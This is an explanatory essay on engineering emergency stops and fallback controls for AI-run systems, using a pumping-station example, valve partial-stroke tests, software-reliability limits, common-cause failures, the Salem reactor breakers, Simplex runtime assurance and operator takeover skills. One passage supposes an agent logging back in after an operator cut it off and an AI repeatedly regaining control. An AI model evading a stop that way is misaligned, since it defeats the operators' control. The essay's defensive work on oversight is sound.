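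Shutdown valves in process plants show where a coverage figure comes from. These valves normally stay open, and closing one fully often means stopping the plant, which is expensive and carries its own risks. Many operators therefore use partial-stroke tests, which move the valve perhaps 15 or 20 per cent of the way and back. These tests show whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it would close completely or leak once closed. Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example that lists the ways a valve can fail, the share of failures each accounts for, and the proportion a partial stroke would reveal.

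| Failure | Share of dangerous hidden failures | Revealed by a partial stroke | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start to close | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Closes too slowly | 24% | 70% | 16.8% |
| Leaks slightly when closed | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaks badly when closed | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 64.8% |

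They then multiply the total by 0.89, a score for how far the test's reading can be trusted, which gives a coverage of about 58 per cent. The score comes from a checklist of ten questions, such as whether the test measures how far the valve moved. An answer of "no" still earns about half the points, so a test that got "no" on every question would score about 0.5. The shares in the table are partly expert judgement too, so the 58 per cent is a reasoned estimate whose second digit means little.

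Even so, partial strokes are useful. If the valve has 0.02 hidden failures a year, monthly partial strokes with 58 per cent coverage and a yearly full closure that finds every hidden failure give an average PFD of 0.0047, compared with 0.01 for the yearly closure alone. An operator could instead save money by keeping the monthly partial strokes and fully closing the valve only every two years, which gives 0.0089. But a full closure may not find every failure. In a valve example in Process Industry Informer, a trade magazine, partial strokes alone achieve 60 per cent coverage. Adding a full closure raises it to 70 per cent, and adding another under operating conditions raises it to 90 per cent.

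For software agents, the equivalent of a partial-stroke test is ordering one idle agent to stop. This would reveal a broken stop command, but it would not show whether the command still works when hundreds of busy agents have started further tasks.

A failure rate describes equipment that worked at first and later broke. Buncefield's red stop button was never connected, so it had no rate of hidden failures to estimate. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* describes one way to account for such cases, which is to add a separate probability of failure that does not depend on testing. Choosing that probability is difficult because it covers mistakes that nobody knows about.

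### When more testing makes things worse

Suppose each test of the cut-off takes it out of service for four hours while the pumps keep running. Testing more often shortens the time that a failure can stay hidden, but adds hours in which the tank has no protection. If d is the downtime per test, the share of time without protection is:

λT/2 + d/T

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when its slope, λ/2 − d/T², is zero, which gives the best interval:

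T = √(2d/λ)

Four hours is 0.000457 of a year, so with 0.02 hidden failures a year the best interval is 0.214 years, or about 11 weeks.

| Interval between tests | Hidden failures | Downtime for testing | Total without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0002 | 0.0238 | 0.0240 |
| 1 month | 0.0008 | 0.0055 | 0.0063 |
| 11 weeks | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0043 |
| 6 months | 0.0050 | 0.0009 | 0.0059 |
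| 1 year | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |

Weekly tests would leave the tank unprotected more than twice as often as annual ones, but the choice matters much less between one month and six months. The operator also needs only a rough estimate of how often the equipment fails, according to *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In its example, a test takes four hours and the best estimate of the failure rate is three per million hours, which gives an interval of 1,633 hours. If the true rate were more than three times as high, keeping to that interval would increase the time without protection by no more than 20 per cent over the best possible schedule.

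The downtime is often avoidable. The station loses no protection if it tests the cut-off while the pumps are off. If a technician can restore the cut-off at once when an emergency begins, Lofgren and colleagues multiply the downtime by the chance that the attempt fails. If that chance is one in ten, the four hours count as 24 minutes, and the best interval between tests drops to about three and a half weeks.

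Tests can also do lasting damage. In *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Golay (2005) lists wear, new defects, removal of the wrong component and incorrect restoration afterwards, and says human errors are typically the most important. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* models two such errors: missing a fault during the test and leaving a good system in a bad state afterwards.

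If one test in 200 left the cut-off disabled until the next test, this would add 0.005 to the share of time without protection, which is more than the total of 0.0043 at the best interval. Changing the interval would not reduce this, because with more frequent tests the error would happen more often but last for less time. It would be better to prevent the error, as the Buncefield switch's manufacturer did by adding the pin that holds the lever up.

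### The limits for software

Software does not corrode or wear out. Any fault is present from installation, and the software fails when an input triggers it. Repeating a test with the same input would give the same result, and the time since the last test has no direct effect on whether the software fails. The chance of failure in a real emergency depends on how likely the emergency is to present an input that the software handles badly, so the zero-failure bound is a better model here than the formula for average PFD.

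For the most demanding uses, testing long enough to prove reliability is impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure. Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from an earlier experiment and calculated that, for one program, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years.

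Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failure should give it only even odds of running that long again without failure. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see it do so for a billion hours. Similarly, someone who starts by treating every PFD as equally likely and then sees 12 drills pass should put the chance that the next 12 all pass at 52 per cent.

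An emergency stop is easier to test than a flight control system because demands on it are rare. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing at its normal operating speed to meet the flight requirement. A program that receives one input a month needs only 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. They call the second figure optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check every answer. But if a simulator can run a 12-minute overflow in one second, it can complete the 2,995 tests needed for a PFD below 0.1 per cent in 50 minutes.

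The simulator then becomes the main source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible, but point out that confidence now depends more on whether the test equipment and the method of judging each result are trustworthy. In their 1993 paper, they suggest handling an uncertain assumption cautiously by counting the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator omits something that would defeat the stop, the PFD claim cannot go below 0.01, even after a million simulated passes.

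Engineers disagree about whether to put numbers on software failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at level 4, the most demanding level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but probably not practical in every case. He therefore thinks that standards are unlikely to require it, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

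The usual alternative is to require stricter development practices at higher safety integrity levels. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what reliability to expect from following the practices for a given level. They also denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can claim for software, since a protection system of a few lines of code is a different case from air traffic control.

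### Adding other evidence to the tests

People assessing a real fallback always know something about it besides its test record. The staff may know that the stop program is short, that two engineers have checked every line, and that similar programs have worked elsewhere. Bayesian methods can combine such evidence with the tests, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible PFD. The staff could not honestly provide one, and a prior chosen for convenience might make the fallback look more reliable than it is.

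*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses the prior distribution that gives the worst result among all those that fit these beliefs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that software will operate without failure.

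Suppose the assessors of the stop program are 90 per cent confident that it has no faults and say nothing about how bad it is otherwise. Before any tests, the worst case is that a faulty program always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand is 10 per cent. A program that always fails would not survive the first drill, however. After 12 passes, the most damaging possibility is a program that fails on about 8 per cent of demands, because it is bad enough to matter and good enough to have got through. Let p be the failure probability of a faulty program. Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure on the next demand as:

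0.1 × p × (1 − p)^12 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)^12)

This is at most about 0.3 per cent for any p. That figure is not directly comparable with the 22 per cent from the zero-failure bound, which is a limit on the PFD itself, but it shows how much 12 passed tests can contribute when there is good evidence from elsewhere. The result depends heavily on that evidence. If the assessors are only 50 per cent confident that the program has no faults, the worst case after 12 passes is 2.2 per cent.

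Littlewood and Strigini apply the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula to a development method that has succeeded every time so far. Assessors who start with no opinion of the method would need eight earlier products, all known to be free of faults, to be 90 per cent confident on track record alone that the ninth is also free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini add that the history of software engineering is "strewn with very strong claims" for particular methods, usually without much evidence.

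A small program that only cuts the pumps' power has a better chance of justifying such confidence than a large AI model, because people can examine all of it and perhaps prove some of its properties. This is a good reason to keep the stop simple and separate from the AI, so that its safety does not depend on confidence in the AI.

Salako's 2022 paper and the one on correlated tests extend the conservative method so that assessors who doubt that their tests are independent can include that doubt in the calculation.

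### After an update

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. An AI system can change when the supplier releases a new version of the model, an engineer edits the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), or an administrator changes the configuration, such as the list of systems that an agent can reach. Strictly speaking, each change ends the run of passes and sets n back to zero. If the pumping station updates its AI every month and holds one drill between updates, n never exceeds one, and the bound never falls below 95 per cent, however many years of passes the station has on file.

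A repair after a failed drill is also an update. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the potential harm from a bad fix is "unbounded", because the fix may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. They see no way to be confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They cite evidence that some large systems, after a long history of fixes, reached a point where the next fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. This evidence comes from conventional software, where an engineer can see which lines have changed. It is usually harder to tell how a new AI model's behaviour has changed.

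Resetting the whole record to zero after an update would discard valid evidence about the parts it did not touch. The float in the high-level cut-off opens the same circuit regardless of the AI's prompt, so its past proof tests still count. Passes lose value only for links that involve the changed part, but these links are easy to overlook. A new model might leave the pumps at a higher speed when the backup controller takes over. A prompt telling an agent to retry lost connections might cause it to log in again after an operator has cut it off. If an administrator moves the agents' accounts to a new login service, the stop panel may keep revoking permissions in the old one.

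Deciding that an update does not affect the stop is therefore a judgement that can be wrong, and the worst-case calculation can allow for this. If the engineers are 90 per cent sure that the update did not affect the stop, the remaining doubt adds as much as ten percentage points to the chance of failure. Twelve new passes under realistic conditions would reduce that addition to about 0.3 points, by the same arithmetic as before. For links that exist only in software, the station could run hundreds of automated drills on a test copy after every update and keep live drills for the pumps and the people.

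Littlewood and Strigini recommend making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main control system, so that engineers can understand how each part affects the whole. Independence also preserves test evidence, because an update to the AI does not invalidate earlier tests of a cut-off that shares no software, settings or login service with it. For everything else, the operator has to know when an update happens, because if the supplier can change the model without notice, nobody at the station can tell whether the last 12 passes still count.

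## Do the backups fail independently?

With annual tests, the pumping station's high-level cut-off has a PFD of 0.01. Suppose the station adds a second cut-off, and either can stop the pumps on its own. The tank then overflows only if both fail, and multiplying the two PFDs gives 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 demands. But this calculation is valid only if one cut-off's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Two identical switches in the same damp tank, serviced by the same technician on the same day, are unlikely to meet that condition.

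A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly separate backups. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever exposes the components to that cause. If a technician packs both float switches with the wrong grease, the grease is the cause and the shared maintenance visit is the coupling mechanism. Sending a different technician to each switch would weaken the coupling, even if one of them still used the wrong grease.

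### The formula for two channels

Engineers call each separate route to a stop a channel. The beta-factor method divides a channel's rate of hidden failures, λ, into a fraction β that disables both channels and a remainder that disables only one. For two channels of which one is enough, exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, gives this simplified formula, where T is again the interval between tests:

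average PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The second term is the single-channel formula applied to the shared failures, since two channels that fail together protect the tank no better than one. The first term covers separate failures. Its divisor is 3 because, as Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, show, once the second channel has failed, an average of a third of the interval remains before the next test. With 0.02 hidden failures a year, annual tests and 5 per cent of failures shared, the result is:

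0.019²/3 + 0.05 × 0.02/2 = 0.00012 + 0.0005 = 0.00062

This is about six times the 0.0001 from simple multiplication, and the shared failures account for four-fifths of it.

| Share of failures that disable both | From separate failures | From shared failures | Average PFD | Improvement on one cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00013 | 0 | 0.00013 | 75 times |
| 1% | 0.00013 | 0.0001 | 0.00023 | 43 times |
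| 5% | 0.00012 | 0.0005 | 0.00062 | 16 times |
| 10% | 0.00011 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 9 times |
| 20% | 0.00009 | 0.002 | 0.0021 | 5 times |

A third identical cut-off would barely help. The chance of all three failing separately would be negligible, but assuming the shared causes would disable all three, the PFD would only fall from 0.00062 to 0.0005. Halving the shared fraction to 2.5 per cent would reduce the PFD to 0.00038 without any new equipment.

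Staggering the tests also helps. Suppose staff still schedule one test a year for each cut-off, but test the two six months apart and check the other immediately whenever they find a fault in one. A shared failure can then stay hidden for at most six months, and the PFD falls to about 0.00033.

The weak point of the calculation is β. At 5 per cent, one pair of cut-offs would suffer a shared failure about once in 1,000 years, so no station can measure β from its own records. In a project for the petroleum industry, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues therefore used operating experience to derive beta factors and checklists for particular types of equipment (*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, 2015). For two copies of the same program, however, 5 per cent would be far too low, because an input that triggers a fault in one copy will normally trigger it in the other.

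### Programs written separately

One remedy is to have several teams write the program separately from the same specification, run all the versions together and use the majority's answer. This is called N-version programming. The case for it rested on the assumption that people who work independently make independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

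Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

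Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

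About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the common mistakes.

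Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They called the development process casual and the 200 acceptance tests too few, and conjectured that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults rather than simultaneous failures. A vote fails when programs fail on the same input, and faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause this. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that had reached the same conclusion as theirs. Those programs were developed by a method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics was on the study team. Knight and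 Leveson agreed that their procedures would not have been enough for life-critical software, but said nobody had shown by experiment that better procedures reduce shared failures.

The reply does not rule out that N-version programming can be useful. On average, a single program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs and a group of three failed on 0.004 per cent, a rate about 17 times lower. Had the programs failed independently at the same average rate, a group of three would have failed on roughly 0.00015 per cent.

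AI coding agents now make it easy to produce extra versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, each program failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs both failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

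Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68 per cent of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419, which suggests that voting removed the unusual mistakes but did little to correct one common mistake. Someone choosing three programs would not know which kind of group they had unless their tests happened to include one of those inputs.

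Testing may never show whether backups fail independently in systems that require extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

### The Salem reactor

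Mechanical backups can also fail together. At Salem Unit 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, the power that held up the control rods ran through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop into the core and stop the reaction. Each breaker had two release devices. An undervoltage device opened the breaker when its coil lost power, and a shunt device opened it when its coil received power. The automatic protection system used only the undervoltage device, but the operators' manual control used both.

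On 22 February 1983, during start-up at 20 per cent power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled for a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. The operators had noticed the falling level and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. The investigation focused on why they had done so and missed the automatic system's failure, according to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. On 25 February, during another start-up, both breakers failed again, and this time the manual shutdown came 25 seconds later.

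The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) describes how the earlier failure came to light. After an NRC team arrived on 26 February and asked questions, the operating company re-examined the computer printout from 22 February. The manual shutdown had worked so quickly that it hid the failure of the automatic one.

In both breakers, the latch in the undervoltage device had jammed. The NRC listed several possible contributors, including dirt, wear and poor lubrication, and thought they had probably combined to cause the jamming. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since they were installed. In January, after a breaker at Unit 2 failed, workers cleaned and lubricated the Unit 1 devices while a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse, watched, but they didn't follow the company's latest recommendations. Both breakers worked on 20 February and failed two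 days later.

Testing had not revealed the problem beforehand. Every week the staff operated the breakers through the shunt devices, which the automatic system did not use, but they tested each undervoltage device only once every two months. The NRC said this testing appeared ineffective at detecting such failures. It considered wear from frequent use of the undervoltage devices the most probable cause.

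There had been other warnings. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* notes earlier reports that only one of a pair of these breakers had failed. When that happens, the other breaker stops the reactor, so the fault looks like a routine repair. The failure should prompt an immediate check of the other breaker, because both may share the same cause.

In the NRC's model of the reactor, one breaker has a 0.0015 chance of failing, but if it fails, the other has a 0.19 chance of failing too. The chance of both failing is therefore about 0.00028, more than 120 times what it would be if the breakers failed independently.

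After Salem, the NRC required reactors of this type and one other to connect the automatic signal to the shunt devices as well. The NRC's *Issue 75* also lists requirements for testing after maintenance and for separate tests of the different release features. According to the NRC's record of a meeting with the task force that studied the accident, W. Kerr asked how adding a different shutdown system addressed a failure due to poor maintenance and management. His question was fair because, although a different device would not jam in the same way, a plant that neglects one device may well neglect the other.

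### How to check redundancy

A redundancy check begins with a map of what each channel needs in order to work. The staff have to trace every item back to its source, because two power sockets may share a fuse and two data centres may share a login service. When Facebook's network failed in October 2021, for example, it took down tools that engineers needed to repair it. A map of the pumping station, before anyone fits a second gauge or a second cut-off, might look like this:

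| Dependency | AI | Backup controller | High-level cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Site supply | Site supply | None, because a power loss stops the pumps |
| Network | Internet and site network | Site network | Direct wiring |
| Cloud provider | One provider | None | None |
| Credentials | Company login service | Company login service | None |
| Level sensor | Main gauge | Main gauge | Its own float |
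| Software | AI model and pump driver | Fixed rules and the same pump driver | None |
| Maintenance | Contractor A | Contractor A | Contractor A |

An entry that appears twice in the same row is a possible common cause of failure. The backup controller shares something with the AI in every row but one, so it is a much weaker backup than its separate box on the wall suggests. The cut-off shares only the contractor with the AI, but that still matters, as the missing padlock at Buncefield showed.

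Next, the staff disable one channel at a time and check that each of the others can stop the pumps without it. If two channels act together in a test, a successful stop shows only that at least one of them works. Salem's manual control, for example, operated both release devices, so it could open a breaker even while the breaker's undervoltage device was jammed.

Then the staff disable each shared service. For example, they might turn off the login service while the AI is still running and try to stop the AI from the panel. If a channel fails that the map doesn't link to the disabled service, the map is incomplete. The service should stay off until stored logins expire, since a panel that works for the first ten minutes of an outage may lock the operator out after an hour. The staff should also check that they can restart the service without logging in to it. The precautions for a live drill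 apply here too.

A maintenance contractor who services two channels could disable both with a single mistake. Staff cannot test for this by switching off a component, but they can identify which mistakes would have that effect and have different people service the two channels on different days.

### Backups that share a model or a sensor

The beta-factor formula assumes that the cause of an emergency has nothing to do with the state of the backup. This is often untrue when the backup resembles the AI it replaces. Suppose a frozen gauge causes 30 per cent of the pumping station's emergencies and the backup controller reads the same gauge. The controller will fail in all of those emergencies and, say, in 1 per cent of the others:

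0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307

Even a controller that never broke down would have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.3, and using ten of them would not lower it. A separate gauge would reduce the PFD to about 0.01, provided the two gauges did not freeze together.

A backup that runs on the same AI model has a similar weakness. A second copy in another data centre is useful if the first loses power. But if the emergency began because the model misinterpreted an unusual input, the copy will probably misinterpret it too. An earlier version of the model may have different faults, but it is likely to share much of the training data, and the operator may have given it the same prompt and tools. A model from another supplier should be less similar, but the results of Ron and colleagues are a reason not to assume that it will fail independently. However, they tested programs written by AI models,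 not models controlling equipment.

The operator can measure some of this overlap by testing the backup on inputs the AI has mishandled. If the AI has mishandled 40 recorded situations and the backup also mishandles 12 of them, the backup's PFD in emergencies of that kind is about 0.3. Its error rate on ordinary inputs might be one in 1,000, but the backup is needed when the AI fails.

### When more backups reduce safety

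In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Each new guard might be a thief's accomplice. Guards may also be less careful when they know others are on duty, and managers may take more risks because they feel better protected.

The last of these effects could cancel most of the benefit of a second cut-off at the pumping station. If 5 per cent of failures are shared, the second cut-off makes the protection 16 times more reliable. But if managers respond by keeping the tank so full that the cut-offs have to act ten times as often, overflows become only 1.6 times less frequent. Operators may also watch the level less closely, much as the control room staff at Buncefield had come to rely on their alarms.

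Added equipment can even cause an accident. In 1966, at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, a metal plate that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The wiring also determines whether a second cut-off helps. If either cut-off can stop the pumps, false stops become about twice as common, which is dangerous for a process that is hard to stop safely. Requiring both to act would prevent most false stops, but exida's formula then gives a PFD of 0.0195, almost twice that of a single cut-off. A common compromise is to fit three cut-offs and let any two stop the pumps. If 5 per cent of failures are shared, this gives a PFD of about 0.00086, and one faulty switch cannot cause a false stop.

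Sagan explains how redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. There is also good evidence that backups help when they work in different ways. Salem's shunt devices opened the breakers both times the undervoltage devices jammed, and voting reduced failures in both programming experiments. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for failures that components could share and change the design to avoid them, rather than leaving such differences to chance. At the pumping station, this would mean adding a flow meter before adding a second level gauge of the same make.

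Two different controllers can also be useful even when no one knows which is right. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on different microprocessors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects, and the crew can still fly and land using backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. But this method needs a safe state to fall back on, and it can't detect an error when both programs make the same mistake.

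### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha described a more deliberate form of diversity in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the process, while a simple controller that engineers can thoroughly verify is on standby. A decision module monitors the process and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still return the process to safety. Runtime assurance is a broader term for monitoring a complex controller during operation and overriding it when necessary. One example is the automatic system that pulls American F-16 fighters out of a dive just before they would hit the ground.

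This arrangement suits an AI because the safety argument does not depend on the AI behaving well. In a simulator, testers can replace the AI with a program that always gives the most dangerous command the pumps will accept. If the tank still does not overflow, a real AI with access to the same controls should not be able to make it overflow. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the assumptions about the pumps, tank and sensors.

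The decision module must switch to the simple controller early enough for the pumps to stop before the tank overflows. Suppose the level rises by 5 centimetres a minute at full inflow. The module checks the level every 30 seconds, the simple controller takes two minutes to start, and the pumps take another 30 seconds to stop. The level can rise by 15 centimetres in those three minutes. Allowing 3 centimetres for measurement error, the module must switch when the level is still 18 centimetres below the brim. If the inflow rose as it did at Buncefield, the module would need about 28 centimetres, so with a setting of 18 the tank would overflow even if the module switched as designed.

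Testing the two controllers separately is not enough, because the simple one takes over a process that the AI has left in an unusual condition. For example, the simple controller might start up with the pumps recorded as off when the AI has left them at full speed. Because of that record, it may not send a stop command when the water reaches the upper limit. Testers should therefore switch controllers with the pumps at different speeds and the water level right at the limit, including at the highest possible inflow.

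They should also check that the AI's later commands do not reach the pumps, and that control does not return to the AI as soon as the level drops. Otherwise the AI could repeatedly fill the tank to the limit, lose control and regain it. A switch that stays tripped until a person resets it would prevent this.

Both controllers depend on the decision module and the switch. If the module and switch together have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002, the PFD of the whole arrangement cannot be lower than 0.002, however thoroughly engineers have verified the simple controller. The module and switch need their own proof tests, and the module needs a level sensor that the AI does not use. The high-level cut-off should also stay in service, because it works even if the module never switches.

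A decision module is much harder to design for software agents than for a tank. A tank has a fixed fill limit, but no single measurement shows how close a team of agents with access to e-mail and payments is to doing irreversible harm. A simple fallback could hold all new payments in a queue, but a person may still have to decide when to use it.

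## Can people decide and take over in time?

Someone has to notice the problem, decide to stop the AI and know what to do next. The decision takes up five of the ten minutes in the pumping station's time budget. The people who make it get little practice, because the AI does the work on ordinary days.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator must then watch the automation and take over when it fails. Takeovers tend to come when something is already wrong with the process, so they demand more skill than ordinary control. But the automation now does the ordinary control that kept the operator skilled.

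An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. According to Bainbridge, an operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become inexperienced again. They may also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. At the pumping station, the tank would overflow before an operator finished this. The first action in an emergency should therefore be one that needs little understanding of the situation, such as stopping the pumps.

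Operators can miss a fault even when their job is to watch for one. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. If a pipe at the pumping station starts to leak, for example, the AI may run the pumps faster and keep the level normal until the pumps reach full speed. The operator then has to take over with little warning and no spare pumping capacity.

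Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Running the process manually would also have given the operators practice.

### What people forget

Bainbridge based her argument on other researchers' studies and did not measure takeovers herself. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much of the automation the pilots could use. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

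The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up fairly well. While arriving at the airport, they strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying by hand and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Turning off only part of the automation sometimes led to more errors than turning off all of it. When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets if they steered by hand but left the automatic throttle and steering guidance on, and 2 of 32 if they turned those off too.

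The pilots' thinking skills were worse, and when they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots could still operate the old navigation equipment, so Casner and colleagues attributed the more serious errors to failing to keep track of where the aircraft was and what came next.

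The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have announced them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

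The lagging altimeter is similar to the pumping station's frozen gauge. All 16 pilots noticed it, but 12 still left their altitude. These were the five who did not check the other altimeters and seven of the 11 who did. All 16 would have passed a drill that stopped timing when the operator noticed a problem.

This experiment had no group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill pilots lost because of automation. But pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that people keep these skills by following what the automation does.

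Evidence from people who work with AI is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether clinicians performed worse without AI after using it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before and some after their clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths in the bowel. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The study covered only three months before and three months after the change, so different patients or seasonal variation could explain some of the drop.

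Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used an AI detection system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The results are also compatible with odds of detection as much as 24 per cent lower than before, so a modest loss of skill remains possible.

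These doctors handled the instrument themselves throughout, with AI helping in one part of the task. Someone who hands a whole job to software agents gets less practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to such agents and adds that people who use them from the start may never learn the skills needed to take over. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the automated plants of her time, because the people monitoring them had once run the process by hand and their successors would not have.

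### How long a takeover takes

Takeover times are best documented for cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a takeover request, or from a visible hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 group means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 83 metres in 2.72 seconds.

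Much of this range depends on what drivers were doing and how urgent the situation was. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Having more time available added 1.35 seconds, which suggests that many drivers take longer when they can. A long takeover time therefore does not always mean that the driver could not have acted sooner.

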